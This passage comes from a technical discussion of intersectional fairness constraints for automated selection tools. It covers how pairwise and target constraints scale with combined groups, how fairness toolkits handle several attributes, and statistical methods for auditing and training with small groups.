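Calmon and colleagues note that one can also apply the constraint within segments of the population, such as people with the same level of education, so a third variable need not be a protected attribute. With three education levels, 14 combined groups give 3 × 91 = 273 pairs. Treating the three age bands as a protected attribute gives 861 pairs, because groups must also be compared across age bands, for example young Black women with older white men. Using segments requires fewer comparisons but permits any gap between segments. If past discrimination affected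 who got an education, the constraint does not address the part of the disparity that resulted.

Some criteria cover more than the combined groups. A regulator might want to list groups at every level of combination, such as women, Black applicants and Black women. Each attribute then either takes one of its K values or is left open, which gives K + 1 possibilities. Leaving every attribute open describes the whole population, so the number of groups is:

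(K₁ + 1)(K₂ + 1) … (K_k + 1) − 1

Two sexes and seven racial categories give 3 × 8 − 1 = 23 groups: 2 sexes, 7 racial categories and 14 combined groups. Ten two-valued attributes give 59,048. But if every combined group must meet the same unweighted limit, constraints on the broader groups are redundant by the averaging argument.

A still larger family contains every union of combined groups, for example "white men and Black women". With |D| combined groups, there are 2 to the power |D| unions, counting the empty one. Four combined groups give 16 unions, 14 give 16,384, and 1,024 give a 309-digit number. An unweighted limit makes the unions redundant too.

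With the weighting by size that Kearns and colleagues use, unions do matter, but one inequality can replace all of them. A union's weighted gap is its surplus or shortfall of selections divided by the number of applicants. The largest surplus comes from joining all the groups with a surplus, and the largest shortfall from joining all the others. The two are equal, because surpluses and shortfalls cancel across the whole pool. So all 2 to the power |D| constraints hold if and only if this one does:

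(sum of the surpluses of all groups above the overall rate) / N ≤ γ

In the pool of 1,000, Black men and white women each have 18 more selections than the overall rate would give them, so the left side is 0.036 for their union. It is at most 0.018 for any single combined group. With a tolerance of 0.02, the constraint therefore allows Black women to be excluded if it covers only the combined groups, but not if it covers their unions.

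### Replacing the pairs with two bounds

The square is avoidable as well. Most pairwise constraints are slack, as an experiment in Calmon and colleagues' preprint illustrates. They applied the pairwise form at ε = 0.1 to about 5,000 criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had published. Their method brought the groups' recorded reoffending rates together:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
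| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Four groups form 12 ordered pairs, so the two outcomes give 24 inequalities. After the change, the only comparisons at the limit are Black men with white women and white men with white women (40.4/36.7 = 1.10). If the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is within the limit, the ratio for every other pair must be too.

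A program can use this without knowing in advance which groups will be highest and lowest. It adds two variables, a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and lets the solver choose their values. With r(d) for the selection rate of group d, the constraints are:

L ≤ r(d) ≤ U for every combined group d

U ≤ (1 + ε)L

If these hold, no two rates can differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. Conversely, if every pair satisfies the limit, setting L to the lowest rate and U to the highest satisfies all the new constraints. The two versions therefore permit the same tools. The new version needs 2|D| + 1 linear constraints and contains no division, so it also works when a rate is zero. To limit differences instead of ratios, the last line becomes U − L ≤ ε.

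All rejection rates lie between 1 − U and 1 − L, so one more constraint, 1 − L ≤ (1 + ε)(1 − U), is enough to cover rejections.

The next table counts inequalities for the selection outcome, with both orders of each pair:

| Combined groups | Every pair | Two bounds | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 14 | 182 | 29 | 28 |
| 42 | 1,722 | 85 | 84 |
| 1,024 | 1,047,552 | 2,049 | 2,048 |

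The method requires a single tolerance for all pairs. If a regulator wanted a tighter tolerance for Black women and white men than for other pairs, that pair would need an additional constraint.

### Choosing a target

When the pairwise form is written with two bounds, it needs only one more constraint than the target form. The usual reason for preferring a target, that it avoids a quadratic number of constraints, is therefore weak. The choice should depend on what each form guarantees.

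A target gives a looser guarantee between groups at the same ε. If the target is a selection rate of 50% and ε is 0.1, each group's rate may lie anywhere from 45% to 55%. Two groups at opposite ends differ by a factor of:

(1 + ε)/(1 − ε) = 1.1/0.9 = 1.22

The pairwise form would allow a factor of 1.10. At ε = 0.25, the target form allows a factor of 1.67, or an impact ratio of 0.6. An employer who wants to guarantee a ratio of 0.8 with the target form has to set ε at 1/9, or about 0.11.

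A target also sets the overall level of selection, which the pairwise form leaves open. In the criminal records, Calmon and colleagues heavily penalised changes that would add an offence to someone's record, so the men's rates came down and the women's stayed the same. With a fixed target, the rates for all four groups would have had to come within 10% of it, even if that meant adding offences.

In their other experiment, on census data about income, Calmon and colleagues used the target form and set the target to the overall rate in the original data. They acknowledge that this may perpetuate the bias in the data, and they regard the choice of a fairer target as largely an open question. Suppose that an employer with equal numbers of male and female applicants used to select 60% of the men and 30% of the women, because its managers turned down qualified women. The overall rate was 45%. A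 target of 45% gives both groups the same rate but keeps the total number of rejections that the managers' bias produced. A target of 60% would correct for this if the men's rate was right.

Often the employer cannot choose the target freely. The overall selection rate is an average of the groups' rates, so if every group is within 10% of the target, the overall rate is too. An employer with ten interviews for 1,000 applicants has an overall rate of 1% and cannot meet a target far from that. A target is most useful where the number of favourable decisions can change, as in lending or bail. Where that number is fixed, the pairwise form achieves the same thing without requiring anyone to justify a target.

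The reference can also be the tool's own overall rate, which moves as the tool changes. This avoids preserving an old rate, but it treats some patterns differently from the pairwise form. If two of four equal-sized groups have a rate of 90% and the other two have 10%, the overall rate is 50% and each group is 40 points from it. If three have 90% and one has 10%, the overall rate is 70% and the group at 10% is 60 points from it. The largest pairwise gap is 80 points in both cases.

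In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) show that the way gaps between groups are measured and combined can change which model looks fairest. They trained seven models on census income data with ten groups defined by sex and race, which gives 45 pairwise gaps but only ten gaps from the mean. They scored the models by several methods, including the largest gap, a sum of gaps and the share of gaps above a threshold. Every model came out fairest under at least one method. In simulations, the methods disagreed more with eight groups than with four. Constraining the gap between every pair of groups amounts to limiting the largest gap. This suits a legal limit, because any one group can complain, but narrowing the other gaps does not help a model meet the constraint.

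### What toolkits do with several attributes

Practitioners are more likely to use a software package than to write these inequalities by hand, and packages differ in how they handle gender and race together. According to *Intersecting Groups*, in the documentation for the open-source Python package Fairlearn, the package's measurement tool reports results for the intersections. It shows an empty intersection as a missing value, and the documentation strongly advises users to report the number of people in each intersection. For training, Fairlearn merges several columns into one list of combined groups, so it applies joint control by default. The *v0.6.2* release notes describe a fix to this step, which had sometimes treated two groups as one because their long names were identical up to a cut-off.

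The package's training constraints use the moving reference. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* explains that the setting `difference_bound` limits the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate, with two linear inequalities per group. Equalized odds needs four per group because the constraint applies separately to qualified and unqualified people, as the Fairlearn reference pages show. New York's 14 combined groups therefore need 56 inequalities.

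The gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound. The package measures parity by comparing the highest group rate with the lowest, as defined in Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, so a user who sets a bound of five points may find a gap of nearly ten, even on the training data, although the software has worked correctly. Similarly, with `ratio_bound` at 0.8, each group's rate must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the overall rate, so two groups can have an impact ratio as low as 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

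The same number thus means different things in different formulas. To guarantee an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between any two groups, the settings are:

| Formula | Setting |
|---|---|
| Calmon and colleagues, pairwise form | ε = 0.25 |
| Calmon and colleagues, target form | ε = 0.111 |
| Foulds and colleagues, differential fairness | ε = 0.223 |
| Yeh and colleagues, relative gap | 0.2 |
| Fairlearn, `ratio_bound` | 0.894 |

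The older interface of IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) instead takes a list of privileged groups and a list of unprivileged groups, which must be disjoint. A user can list combined groups, but the standard measures pool the groups in each list before comparing the two sides. If an auditor of the four-group New York table enters white men as privileged and the other three groups as unprivileged, the rates are 52.2% and 47.4%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.91, even though the ratio for Black men alone is 0.81.

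Newer parts of AIF360 can examine the separate groups within the pool. One function computes any chosen measure for every intersectional group, and the package's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* lists a smoothed version of differential fairness. These functions measure gaps but do not by themselves constrain a model.

A third package, fairret, treats each attribute separately. Its tutorial *Complex Sensitive Features* uses sex, race and age, and mixes discrete and continuous features, so age does not have to be cut into bands. With one column per attribute value, the constraints are univariate unless the user adds columns for combinations. Someone who supplies gender and race to both packages may therefore get joint constraints from Fairlearn and univariate constraints from fairret. It is worth testing either package on a small crossed pattern before relying on it, since joint constraints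 should reject the pattern and univariate ones should accept it.

### The growth that remains

Neither the two bounds nor a target reduces |D|. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* counts the groups defined by one or more protected attributes in real census data from California. Four attributes produce 1,229 groups, six produce 47,339, and 12 produce 56,008,799.

Training can be feasible even with this many possible constraints. The paper's method starts without fairness constraints, looks for the group that the current model treats worst, and adds a constraint only if that group exceeds the tolerance. No run had to constrain more than 47 groups. So few were enough partly because the criterion applies Kearns and colleagues' weighting by size to false positive rates. With the tolerance of 0.01 used in most of the experiments, a group with less than 1% of the people can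 never violate it. Most of the 56 million groups are probably far smaller than that. An unweighted limit would apply to all of them, and the experiments do not show how many constraints it would need.

A modern solver can easily handle 2,049 linear constraints, but each one refers to the selection rate of a real group of people, and the groups shrink as attributes are added. New York's intersectional example has 2,571 applicants, or about 184 for each of its 14 combined groups. Dividing each group into three age bands would reduce the average to 61. Grouping the same applicants by ten two-valued attributes instead would reduce it to 2.5.

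## Whether the data can support the comparison

The selection rate of a small group varies a lot by chance. The lowest impact ratio varies even more, because it compares the two most extreme rates in the table. An auditor needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce before treating an observed gap as evidence of discrimination.

### How chance imitates discrimination

Suppose that 700 people apply, and a tool selects them at a true rate of 50% whatever their gender or race. In a group of n people, the observed rate has a standard error of √(0.25/n). The next table divides the 700 into equal groups and uses a normal approximation to calculate the expected difference between the highest and lowest observed rates:

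| Groups | People in each | Expected gap | Expected lowest-to-highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 350 | 3.0 points | 0.94 |
| 4 | 175 | 7.8 points | 0.86 |
| 7 | 100 | 13.5 points | 0.76 |
| 14 | 50 | 24.1 points | 0.61 |

The ratio falls because smaller groups have noisier rates, and because the highest and lowest of 14 noisy rates are further apart than two noisy rates would be. Even though this tool treats every group the same, it would fail the four-fifths rule in about 0.3% of samples with two groups and more than 99% with 14.

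Each of the 14 groups would need about 450 people for the tool to pass in 95% of samples. If the tool selected only 10% of applicants, each group would need about 4,100, because a 20% shortfall is then only two percentage points.

Chance can also hide discrimination. In New York's first example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. If its true selection rate for them were 30%, against 52.2% for white men, it would about one time in ten select at least eight of the 17 and so pass the four-fifths rule. If its true rate for them were also 52.2%, it would fail about one time in four. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) adds that auditors who ignore estimation error can miss small but statistically significant disparities in large groups.

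Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examine six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the variance. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between five and 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences on average. A table of 14 combined groups will therefore tend to show more disparity than one of two sexes, even if the true disparity is the same.

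For the variance, they derive the exact size of the error. If σₖ is the standard error of group k's rate, then:

expected observed variance = true variance + average of σₖ²

An auditor can correct the variance by subtracting an estimate of the last term. With 14 groups of 50 and a true rate of 50% in each, σₖ² is 0.005. The observed variance is then also 0.005 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The correction brings that average back to zero.

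The corrected variance still needs a margin of error. A common way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. But resampling adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers. They tested this "double-corrected" method on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true variance:

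| | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed the result on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census income records and compared its true positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities for both attributes, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. So noise can mislead an auditor even with one attribute at a time if some categories are very small, such as the oldest of the eight age groups, which had only 0.1% of the test data.

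A corrected variance is useful for comparing whole models, but it can't replace the comparisons the law requires. If 13 groups have a rate of 50% and one has a rate of 30%, the standard deviation across groups is only 5.3 points, while the impact ratio is 0.60.

### Whether a constraint holds for new applicants

A model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new applicants, because the rates in the training data are themselves estimates. Calmon and colleagues address this in their Proposition 3. Suppose that their pre-processing method meets the target form of the constraint, with tolerance ε, on n training records. With probability 1 − β, the gap for new people from the same population is then at most:

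ε + O(√(log(n/β)/n))

The O means that the extra error shrinks at this rate, up to a constant. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data. The constant depends on how finely the data are divided, and the paper's appendix gives it explicitly. Once n is large enough, each group's true rate differs from its rate in the training data by at most a factor of e^h, where:

h = √( 3/(n·c) · [m · log(e(n + m)/m) + log(1/β)] )

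Here c is the share of records in the rarest combination of group and outcome, and m is the number of possible combinations of group, outcome and other features. Moving from univariate to joint control raises m and lowers c, and both changes weaken the guarantee. If the rarest combination becomes ten times rarer, the guarantee needs about ten times as much data. If it never occurs, as in the pool of 1,000 where the tool selects no Black women, the proposition does not apply. In the pairwise form, two groups' rates can move in opposite directions, so their ratio can widen by a factor of up to e^(2h).

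The formula is too cautious for planning an audit. The criminal records that Calmon and colleagues used have four combined groups, two outcomes and 18 combinations of age, charge and prior offences, so m is 144. If the rarest combination of group and outcome made up 5% of the records, a 95% guarantee that no rate drifts by more than about 10% would take more than ten million records, but the dataset has about 5,000. The drift is usually much smaller than this worst case. For example, a rate of 50% in a group of 250 has a standard error of 3.2 points.

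The proposition is more useful for identifying what weakens a constraint. Calmon and colleagues recommend grouping similar values when data are too scarce. They also warn that "control may not be meaningful" where there are too few samples to verify discrimination.

Foulds and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the error for each group depends on that group's size. For the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues, the error depends on the size of the whole dataset. In New York's example, the selection rate for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The number of them selected, as a share of all 2,571 applicants, has a standard error of less than 0.1 points. This weighted figure is precise because the group barely affects it, and it provides no more information about how the tool treats these women.

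*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* favours maximum subgroup discrepancy partly because it needs relatively little data. This measure is the largest difference, across groups, between a group's share of the selected and its share of the rejected. The paper proves that, for any given model, the measure is a rescaled version of the size-weighted gap, so small groups barely affect it either.

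### How many people a test needs

The sample complexity of a test is the number of data points it needs to be reliable. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, study a test that has to distinguish between two possibilities. Either every group has the same rate, or at least one group's rate differs from the average by ε or more. They prove that, with |D| groups of equal size, any such test on randomly drawn people needs a sample of at least the order of:

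|D| / ε²

Detecting a gap of ε in one group takes on the order of 1/ε² people, and any of the groups could be the one that differs. Kearns and colleagues had already shown that a sample of this order is enough.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate that, with 50,000 people and a gap of ten points, the test is feasible for at most 2^17.6 groups, or about 199,000. But they allow an error probability of 45%, barely better than tossing a coin. With an error probability of 5%, their formula gives a limit of about 1,900 groups, fewer than the 2,048 that eleven two-valued attributes produce. Both figures are upper limits, and a practical test may only work for fewer groups.

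They propose relaxing the criterion so that it needs less data. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a measure from finance, where it gives the average loss in the worst share of cases. For fairness, the auditor chooses a weight for each group and a level α, then calculates CVaR as follows:

1. Find the gap between each group's rate and the weighted average rate.
2. Take the groups with the largest gaps, up to a total weight of 1 − α.
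3. Calculate the weighted average of their gaps.

CVaR is the average gap across all groups at α = 0 and across the worst tenth at α = 0.9. With equal weights, a high enough α leaves only the worst group, so CVaR equals the largest gap.

For fixed α and ε, and many groups, testing CVaR takes at most a constant times √|D| people, which can be fewer than the number of groups. The test uses pairs of people from the same group. If selection rates differ between groups, two people from the same group receive the same decision more often than two people drawn at random. The number of same-group pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so they start to appear in a sample of about √|D| people. These pairs provide an estimate of the variance between groups, which rises with CVaR. For equal weights, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that no test on randomly drawn people can improve on the square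 root.

The required number no longer depends on |D| if the auditor can request people from particular groups. The auditor draws groups at random and examines two people from each. The number of people is then of the order of:

1 / (ε⁴(1 − α)²)

This result also requires every group's weight to be below a small multiple of ε⁴. For a gap of ten points, ε⁴ is 0.01%, so the result only covers audits with many thousands of groups. At α = 0.9, the formula gives one million samples, compared with 100|D| for testing the largest gap. The constants are unknown, but there is little reason to use CVaR for New York's 14 groups.

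CVaR works best when a tool treats many groups badly. In one set of simulations with 1,024 groups, a fifth of the groups had a selection rate of 5% and the rest had 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored each test by the area under its error curve, where 0 is perfect. The CVaR tests scored below 0.2 with 300 people, while the test for the largest gap never scored below 0.3. When the groups were equally common and the auditor could request people from particular groups, 100 people were enough for a nearly perfect score.

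The criterion gives much less protection to a single group. Suppose 100 groups have equal weight, and a tool selects half of the applicants in each of 99 groups and nobody in the last. The largest gap is 49.5 points. At α = 0.9, CVaR averages that gap with nine gaps of half a point, which gives 5.4 points, so the tool passes at a tolerance of ten points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overlook rare groups. They recommend it when the sample is too small to test the largest gap, with α as high as the data allow. The test also doesn't identify which groups have the low rates, so an auditor who finds a disparity still has to look for them.

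### Estimating the rates of small groups

An employer who wants to constrain a particular group needs an estimate of its rate. The simplest remedy for small counts is the constant that Foulds and colleagues add to each group's selections and rejections, known as a Dirichlet prior and written α here. (This α has nothing to do with the level in CVaR.) The estimated rate is then:

(number selected + α) / (number of people + 2α)

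This avoids rates of exactly zero and gives an estimate for groups with no members. With enough data, the constant no longer matters. With α = 1, the estimate for the 17 women in New York's example rises from 41.2% to 42.1%, so the prior does little harm but also removes little of the noise.

The prior fails when many groups are nearly empty. Molina and Loiseau point out that an empty group gets an estimate of exactly 50%, so it cannot have the highest or lowest estimate, however badly the tool would treat its members. If all the groups are small, the measured disparity also depends mainly on α, as in the earlier example of a group with one applicant.

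A better approach is to estimate from the data how strongly to adjust each group. Empirical Bayes methods move each group's rate towards the overall rate, and move small groups further:

adjusted rate = w · (group's rate) + (1 − w) · (overall rate), with w = n/(n + λ)

*MESD* (2026) applies this formula to the stability of a model's explanations across intersectional groups, but it also works for selection rates. A suitable λ is p(1 − p)/τ², where p is the overall rate and τ² is the true variance between groups. Lum and colleagues' correction can estimate τ².

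Suppose that the true rates in New York's example vary between groups with a standard deviation of five points. With an overall rate of 47.5%, λ is about 100:

| Group | People | Observed rate | Weight, w | Adjusted rate | Adjusted ratio to white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 52.2% | 0.80 | 51.3% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 42.0% | 0.69 | 43.7% | 0.85 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 41.2% | 0.15 | 46.6% | 0.91 |

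Native American or Alaska Native women have the lowest observed rate. After the adjustment, Black men have the lowest rate of the three groups, which better reflects the evidence. But the adjustment can also hide severe discrimination. If the tool had rejected all 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, the formula would still estimate their rate at 40.6%. An auditor should therefore publish both rates and never clear a tool on the adjusted rate alone.

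Regression can use more information than the overall rate alone. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women in the set, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Gender, age and ethnicity together form 32 groups, eight of which have fewer than ten people.

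Their method first calculates each group's rate in the usual way, then fits a linear model that predicts these rates from the attributes and their interactions. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data about other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. Because the model includes every interaction, it can reproduce the observed rates exactly if the data are strong enough, but a penalty on large coefficients discourages this when the evidence is weak. In tests on two public datasets and on partly simulated data, Herlihy and colleagues found the method considerably more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for small groups. It also outperformed more sophisticated alternatives, including a Bayesian regression method.

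The regression works well when the rates for combined groups mostly follow from the rates for single attributes, which is not the case in a crossed pattern. In the pool of 1,000, every marginal rate is 90%, so a least-squares model without interactions estimates 90% for Black women, although the tool selected none of the 20. An auditor can detect this with a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the simpler model fits the observed rates. Herlihy and colleagues use such tests to find which combinations of attributes matter. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of 20 rejections in a row would be 1 in 10²⁰, so the test would easily reject the simpler model. With only two Black women, the evidence would be much weaker.

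Interactions are also harder to measure than marginal gaps. With four groups of equal size and similar rates, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the gender gap, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as much data. In the four-group New York table, the interaction is 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from −7.4 to 16.9, so the data are consistent both with no interaction and with a large one.

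### Merging attributes when the data allow it

Molina and Loiseau estimate the overall joint gap without estimating a rate for every combined group. They start with the sum of the marginal log ratios, which equals the joint gap if the attributes are independent both overall and among people who received the same decision. To account for some of the dependence, they merge attributes into blocks, for example gender with race and age with disability. They measure every combination within each block, then add the blocks' log ratios as if the blocks were independent.

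A greedy algorithm chooses the blocks:

1. Put each attribute in a block of its own.
2. Consider every merger of two blocks. Discard a merger if any combination of values in a block has no selected or no rejected people.
3. Among the remaining mergers, choose the one that leaves the least dependence between blocks, measured by the quantity s\*.
4. Repeat until no merger is possible.

With more data, the algorithm can merge more attributes. Eventually it merges all of them into one block, and the estimate becomes the joint gap. The auditor can also require more than one person for each combination and decision.

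Molina and Loiseau tested the method on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census. They trained a random forest to predict poverty and selected 12 sets of eight protected attributes for which every combination of attribute values appeared in the full data with both predictions. They could therefore calculate the true joint gap in the data and compare it with estimates from samples of 100 to 2,000 people. Eight attributes form at least 256 combined groups, so even the largest samples had fewer than eight people per group on average.

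The partition method gave more accurate estimates overall than the Dirichlet prior. Even with 2,000 people, the Dirichlet estimates hardly changed between sets of attributes with very different true gaps. They sometimes looked accurate, but only because the chosen α happened to produce values in the right range.

The method still misses interactions between attributes in different blocks, so if gender and race stay separate, a crossed pattern between them adds nothing to the estimate. The third step makes this less likely, because a crossed pattern makes gender and race dependent among the selected, and merging them removes that dependence. But they can be merged only if the data contain every combination. The method also produces one figure for the whole tool, so an employer cannot use it to identify which group to protect.

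Merging attributes keeps every combination within a block separate, whereas merging small groups into a category such as "other" can hide the gaps between them.

### Collecting more data from small groups

None of these methods creates new information about a small group. If an auditor can choose whom to sample, the most direct remedy is to include more people from the groups with too few. If the auditor could divide New York's 2,571 applicants equally among the 14 groups, each group would have about 184 people. A 95% interval around a rate of 50% would then extend about seven percentage points either way, compared with more than 20 for a group of 17.

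Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a compromise between equal and proportional sampling for their CVaR test, in which the number of people sampled from each group is proportional to the group's weight to the power of 2/3. A group with one eighth of another's weight supplies a quarter as many people instead of an eighth. For a joint constraint with the same tolerance for every group, sampling equal numbers from each group is the more natural choice. The auditor must then weight the groups by their real shares when calculating marginal rates, because the sample no longer reflects the applicant pool.

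An employer cannot recruit more applicants from a small group just for an audit, but it can run an automated screener on past applications. It can also combine several years of data if the tool has not changed.

### A checking procedure

An auditor can combine these precautions in five steps:

1. Before calculating any rates, write down the groups, the comparisons and the tolerance.
2. For every group, report the number of people, the number selected, the rate and a confidence interval.
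3. Calculate an interval for each gap and compare it with the tolerance.
4. Simulate a tool with equal rates and the same group sizes, and find out how often it produces a disparity as large as the observed one.
5. Where the result is unclear, collect more data or use a regression, and publish the observed rates next to the modelled ones.

The second step includes groups below New York's 2% cut-off. In the third step, a constraint is met if the whole interval is within the tolerance and violated if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the data do not settle the question. The table applies the second and third steps to five groups from New York's example, with white men as the comparison group and a tolerance of nine points:

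| Group | Selected | Rate (95% interval) | Gap to white men, in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% (47.4 to 57.0) | – | – |
| White women | 197 of 385 | 51.2% (46.2 to 56.1) | 1.0 (−5.9 to 8.0) | Met |
| Black women | 75 of 164 | 45.7% (38.3 to 53.4) | 6.5 (−2.6 to 15.5) | Unclear |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% (35.8 to 48.5) | 10.1 (2.1 to 18.2) | Unclear |
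| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% (21.6 to 64.0) | 11.0 (−12.9 to 34.9) | Unclear |

The intervals for the gaps use a normal approximation, which is rough for a group of 17. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* argues for methods that adapt to very small groups.

Only the interval for Black men excludes zero, which is some evidence of a gap but not enough to establish that it exceeds nine points. The auditor would need about 770 people in each of the two groups to estimate a gap to within five points either way.

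The first step matters because the largest of many gaps is often large by chance. The gap between white men and Black men is 2.5 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 5% level if the auditor chose the comparison in advance. If the auditor picked it as the most striking of all 91 pairs, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, would require about 3.5 standard errors.

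*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a summary that compares each group with everyone outside it and counts only the statistically significant part of the gap, so that many tiny groups don't together produce a false alarm. Black men's rate is about six points below that of all other applicants, but the interval for that gap runs from roughly −1 to 13, so they would add nothing to the total. A group with almost no data would usually add nothing either, whatever its true rate. An auditor who uses such a summary should therefore also report the upper end of each interval, which is almost 35 points for the gap between the 17 women and white men.

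## Training a model under joint constraints

Once an employer has confirmed that a gap exceeds the tolerance, it can close the gap by changing the training data, the learning algorithm or the finished tool's scores. Each option includes methods that handle several protected attributes. Some methods guarantee that the gap stays within the tolerance on the training data, while others only push the model towards that limit. Several also require an applicant's gender and race as inputs at the time of the decision, which can be unlawful.

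### Rewriting the records

Calmon and colleagues alter the data before a model learns from them. For each combination of protected attributes d, other features x and recorded outcome y, their method calculates the probability of replacing x and y with new values x̂ and ŷ. Gender and race stay as recorded. A solver chooses the probabilities that minimise

Δ(p(x̂, ŷ), p(x, y))

subject to two limits:

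- the joint constraint on p(ŷ | d), the new outcome rate of each combined group
- E[δ | d, x, y] ≤ c, for every combination of d, x and y

Δ measures how much the altered dataset as a whole differs from the original. If Δ is small, a model trained on the altered data should resemble one trained on the original. The practitioner sets δ, the penalty for changing one person's record, and c is the limit on such changes.

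Without the budget, the solver could replace everyone's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. Outcome rates would be equal in every group and the overall distribution would stay the same, but a person's record would no longer describe that person. The budget applies to each type of person separately because a limit on the average would allow drastic changes to rare types.

The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Each group's new outcome rate is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, and so is the expected penalty for changing a record. The ratio limit |p/q − 1| ≤ ε can be rewritten as (1 − ε)q ≤ p ≤ (1 + ε)q, which is linear. Joint control adds more inequalities than univariate control, but they are also linear.

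In the experiment on criminal records, Calmon and colleagues set a penalty of 10,000 for adding an offence to someone's record, which in effect forbids it. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the method lowered the recorded reoffending rates of both groups of men to 40.4% (from 59.3% for Black men) and left the women's rates unchanged. White women had the lowest rate, 36.7%, and the method could not raise it, so no other group's rate could exceed 36.7% × 1.1 = 40.4%. To meet this limit, the method erased about 32% of Black men's recorded reoffences and 6% of white men's.

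With the tighter budget of c = 0.25, there was no solution for ε below about 0.2. This is because the method can erase at most a quarter of Black men's reoffences if each erasure counts as 1 against the budget. Their rate then cannot fall below 44.5%, which is 1.21 times white women's. (The paper gives the value as 2, but then even the looser budget would have kept the rate at 44.5% or above. A value of 1 fits both results.) An employer in this position has to accept a larger gap or larger changes to people's records.

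The method also changed some features, for example by moving some young men into the 25–45 age band. White men in that band with one to three prior offences had a higher recorded reoffending rate than before, although the rate for white men as a whole fell. The constraint does not protect groups defined by age or prior offences.

Calmon and colleagues leave the effect on trained models to future work, so their preprint gives no figure for lost accuracy. They report only that Δ, here the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, was 0.021.

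Their guarantee is simplest when the model may use gender and race, though they acknowledge that this may qualify as disparate treatment. When the model may not use them, the guarantee still holds if gender and race add nothing to the prediction once the transformed features are known. That condition makes the problem nonconvex. One workaround is to change only the features and keep the original relation between features and outcome. An existing model can then still be used, but the constraints may have no solution.

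### A game between a learner and an auditor

Calmon and colleagues' solver needs a constraint for each group. That is impractical for the very large class of subgroups that Kearns and colleagues want to protect, so they train the model as a game between two algorithms. The version they tested works as follows:

1. The learner trains a model that minimises the error rate plus the penalties imposed so far.
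2. The auditor looks at the average behaviour of all the models so far and searches for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap.
3. If that gap exceeds the tolerance γ, the auditor imposes a penalty for it. Otherwise it imposes none.
4. After many rounds, the final tool makes each decision with one of the learner's models, chosen at random.

The penalties determine the loss for each training example. If a subgroup has too many false positives, the loss for selecting its unqualified members rises. The learner then solves an ordinary classification problem with these losses. At equilibrium, the learner cannot reduce its total loss and the auditor cannot find a larger violation, so the result is the most accurate mixture of models that meets the constraints.

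The auditor's search for the worst-treated subgroup is the hard part. Suppose a tool selects 50% of all applicants but only 20% of a subgroup that makes up 30% of them. The gap in selection rates is 0.3, and weighting it by the subgroup's share gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Someone who guesses "rejected" for members of this subgroup and "selected" for everyone else is right 68% of the time. When the overall selection rate is 50%, the accuracy of such a guess always exceeds 50% by twice the weighted gap. Finding the worst-treated subgroup therefore amounts to finding the rule that best predicts the tool's decisions from protected attributes alone.

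Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Here, an algorithm must find a rule that beats chance whenever some rule in a given class does so by a clear margin, with no assumption about how the labels arose. Researchers had already shown that this is computationally hard in the worst case, even for conjunctions such as "Black women over 40", so under standard assumptions no algorithm can audit every dataset in polynomial time.

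This hardness comes from the number of subgroups, so an auditor with only New York's 14 combined groups can check each one. For larger classes, Kearns and colleagues use linear regression to search for the worst subgroup, which is fast but can miss it. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* tested their software, GerryFair, against an exact solver on five census datasets. The solver consistently found linear subgroups with notably larger gaps, so GerryFair can pass a model that breaks the limit.

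Kearns and colleagues ran the simpler of their two algorithms. The more complex one provably comes close to the optimum in a polynomial number of rounds, if both players can solve their learning problems exactly. But for a dataset of 1,994 records, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, its formula requires about 6.6 million rounds. The simpler algorithm is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, but in practice it had mostly settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds.

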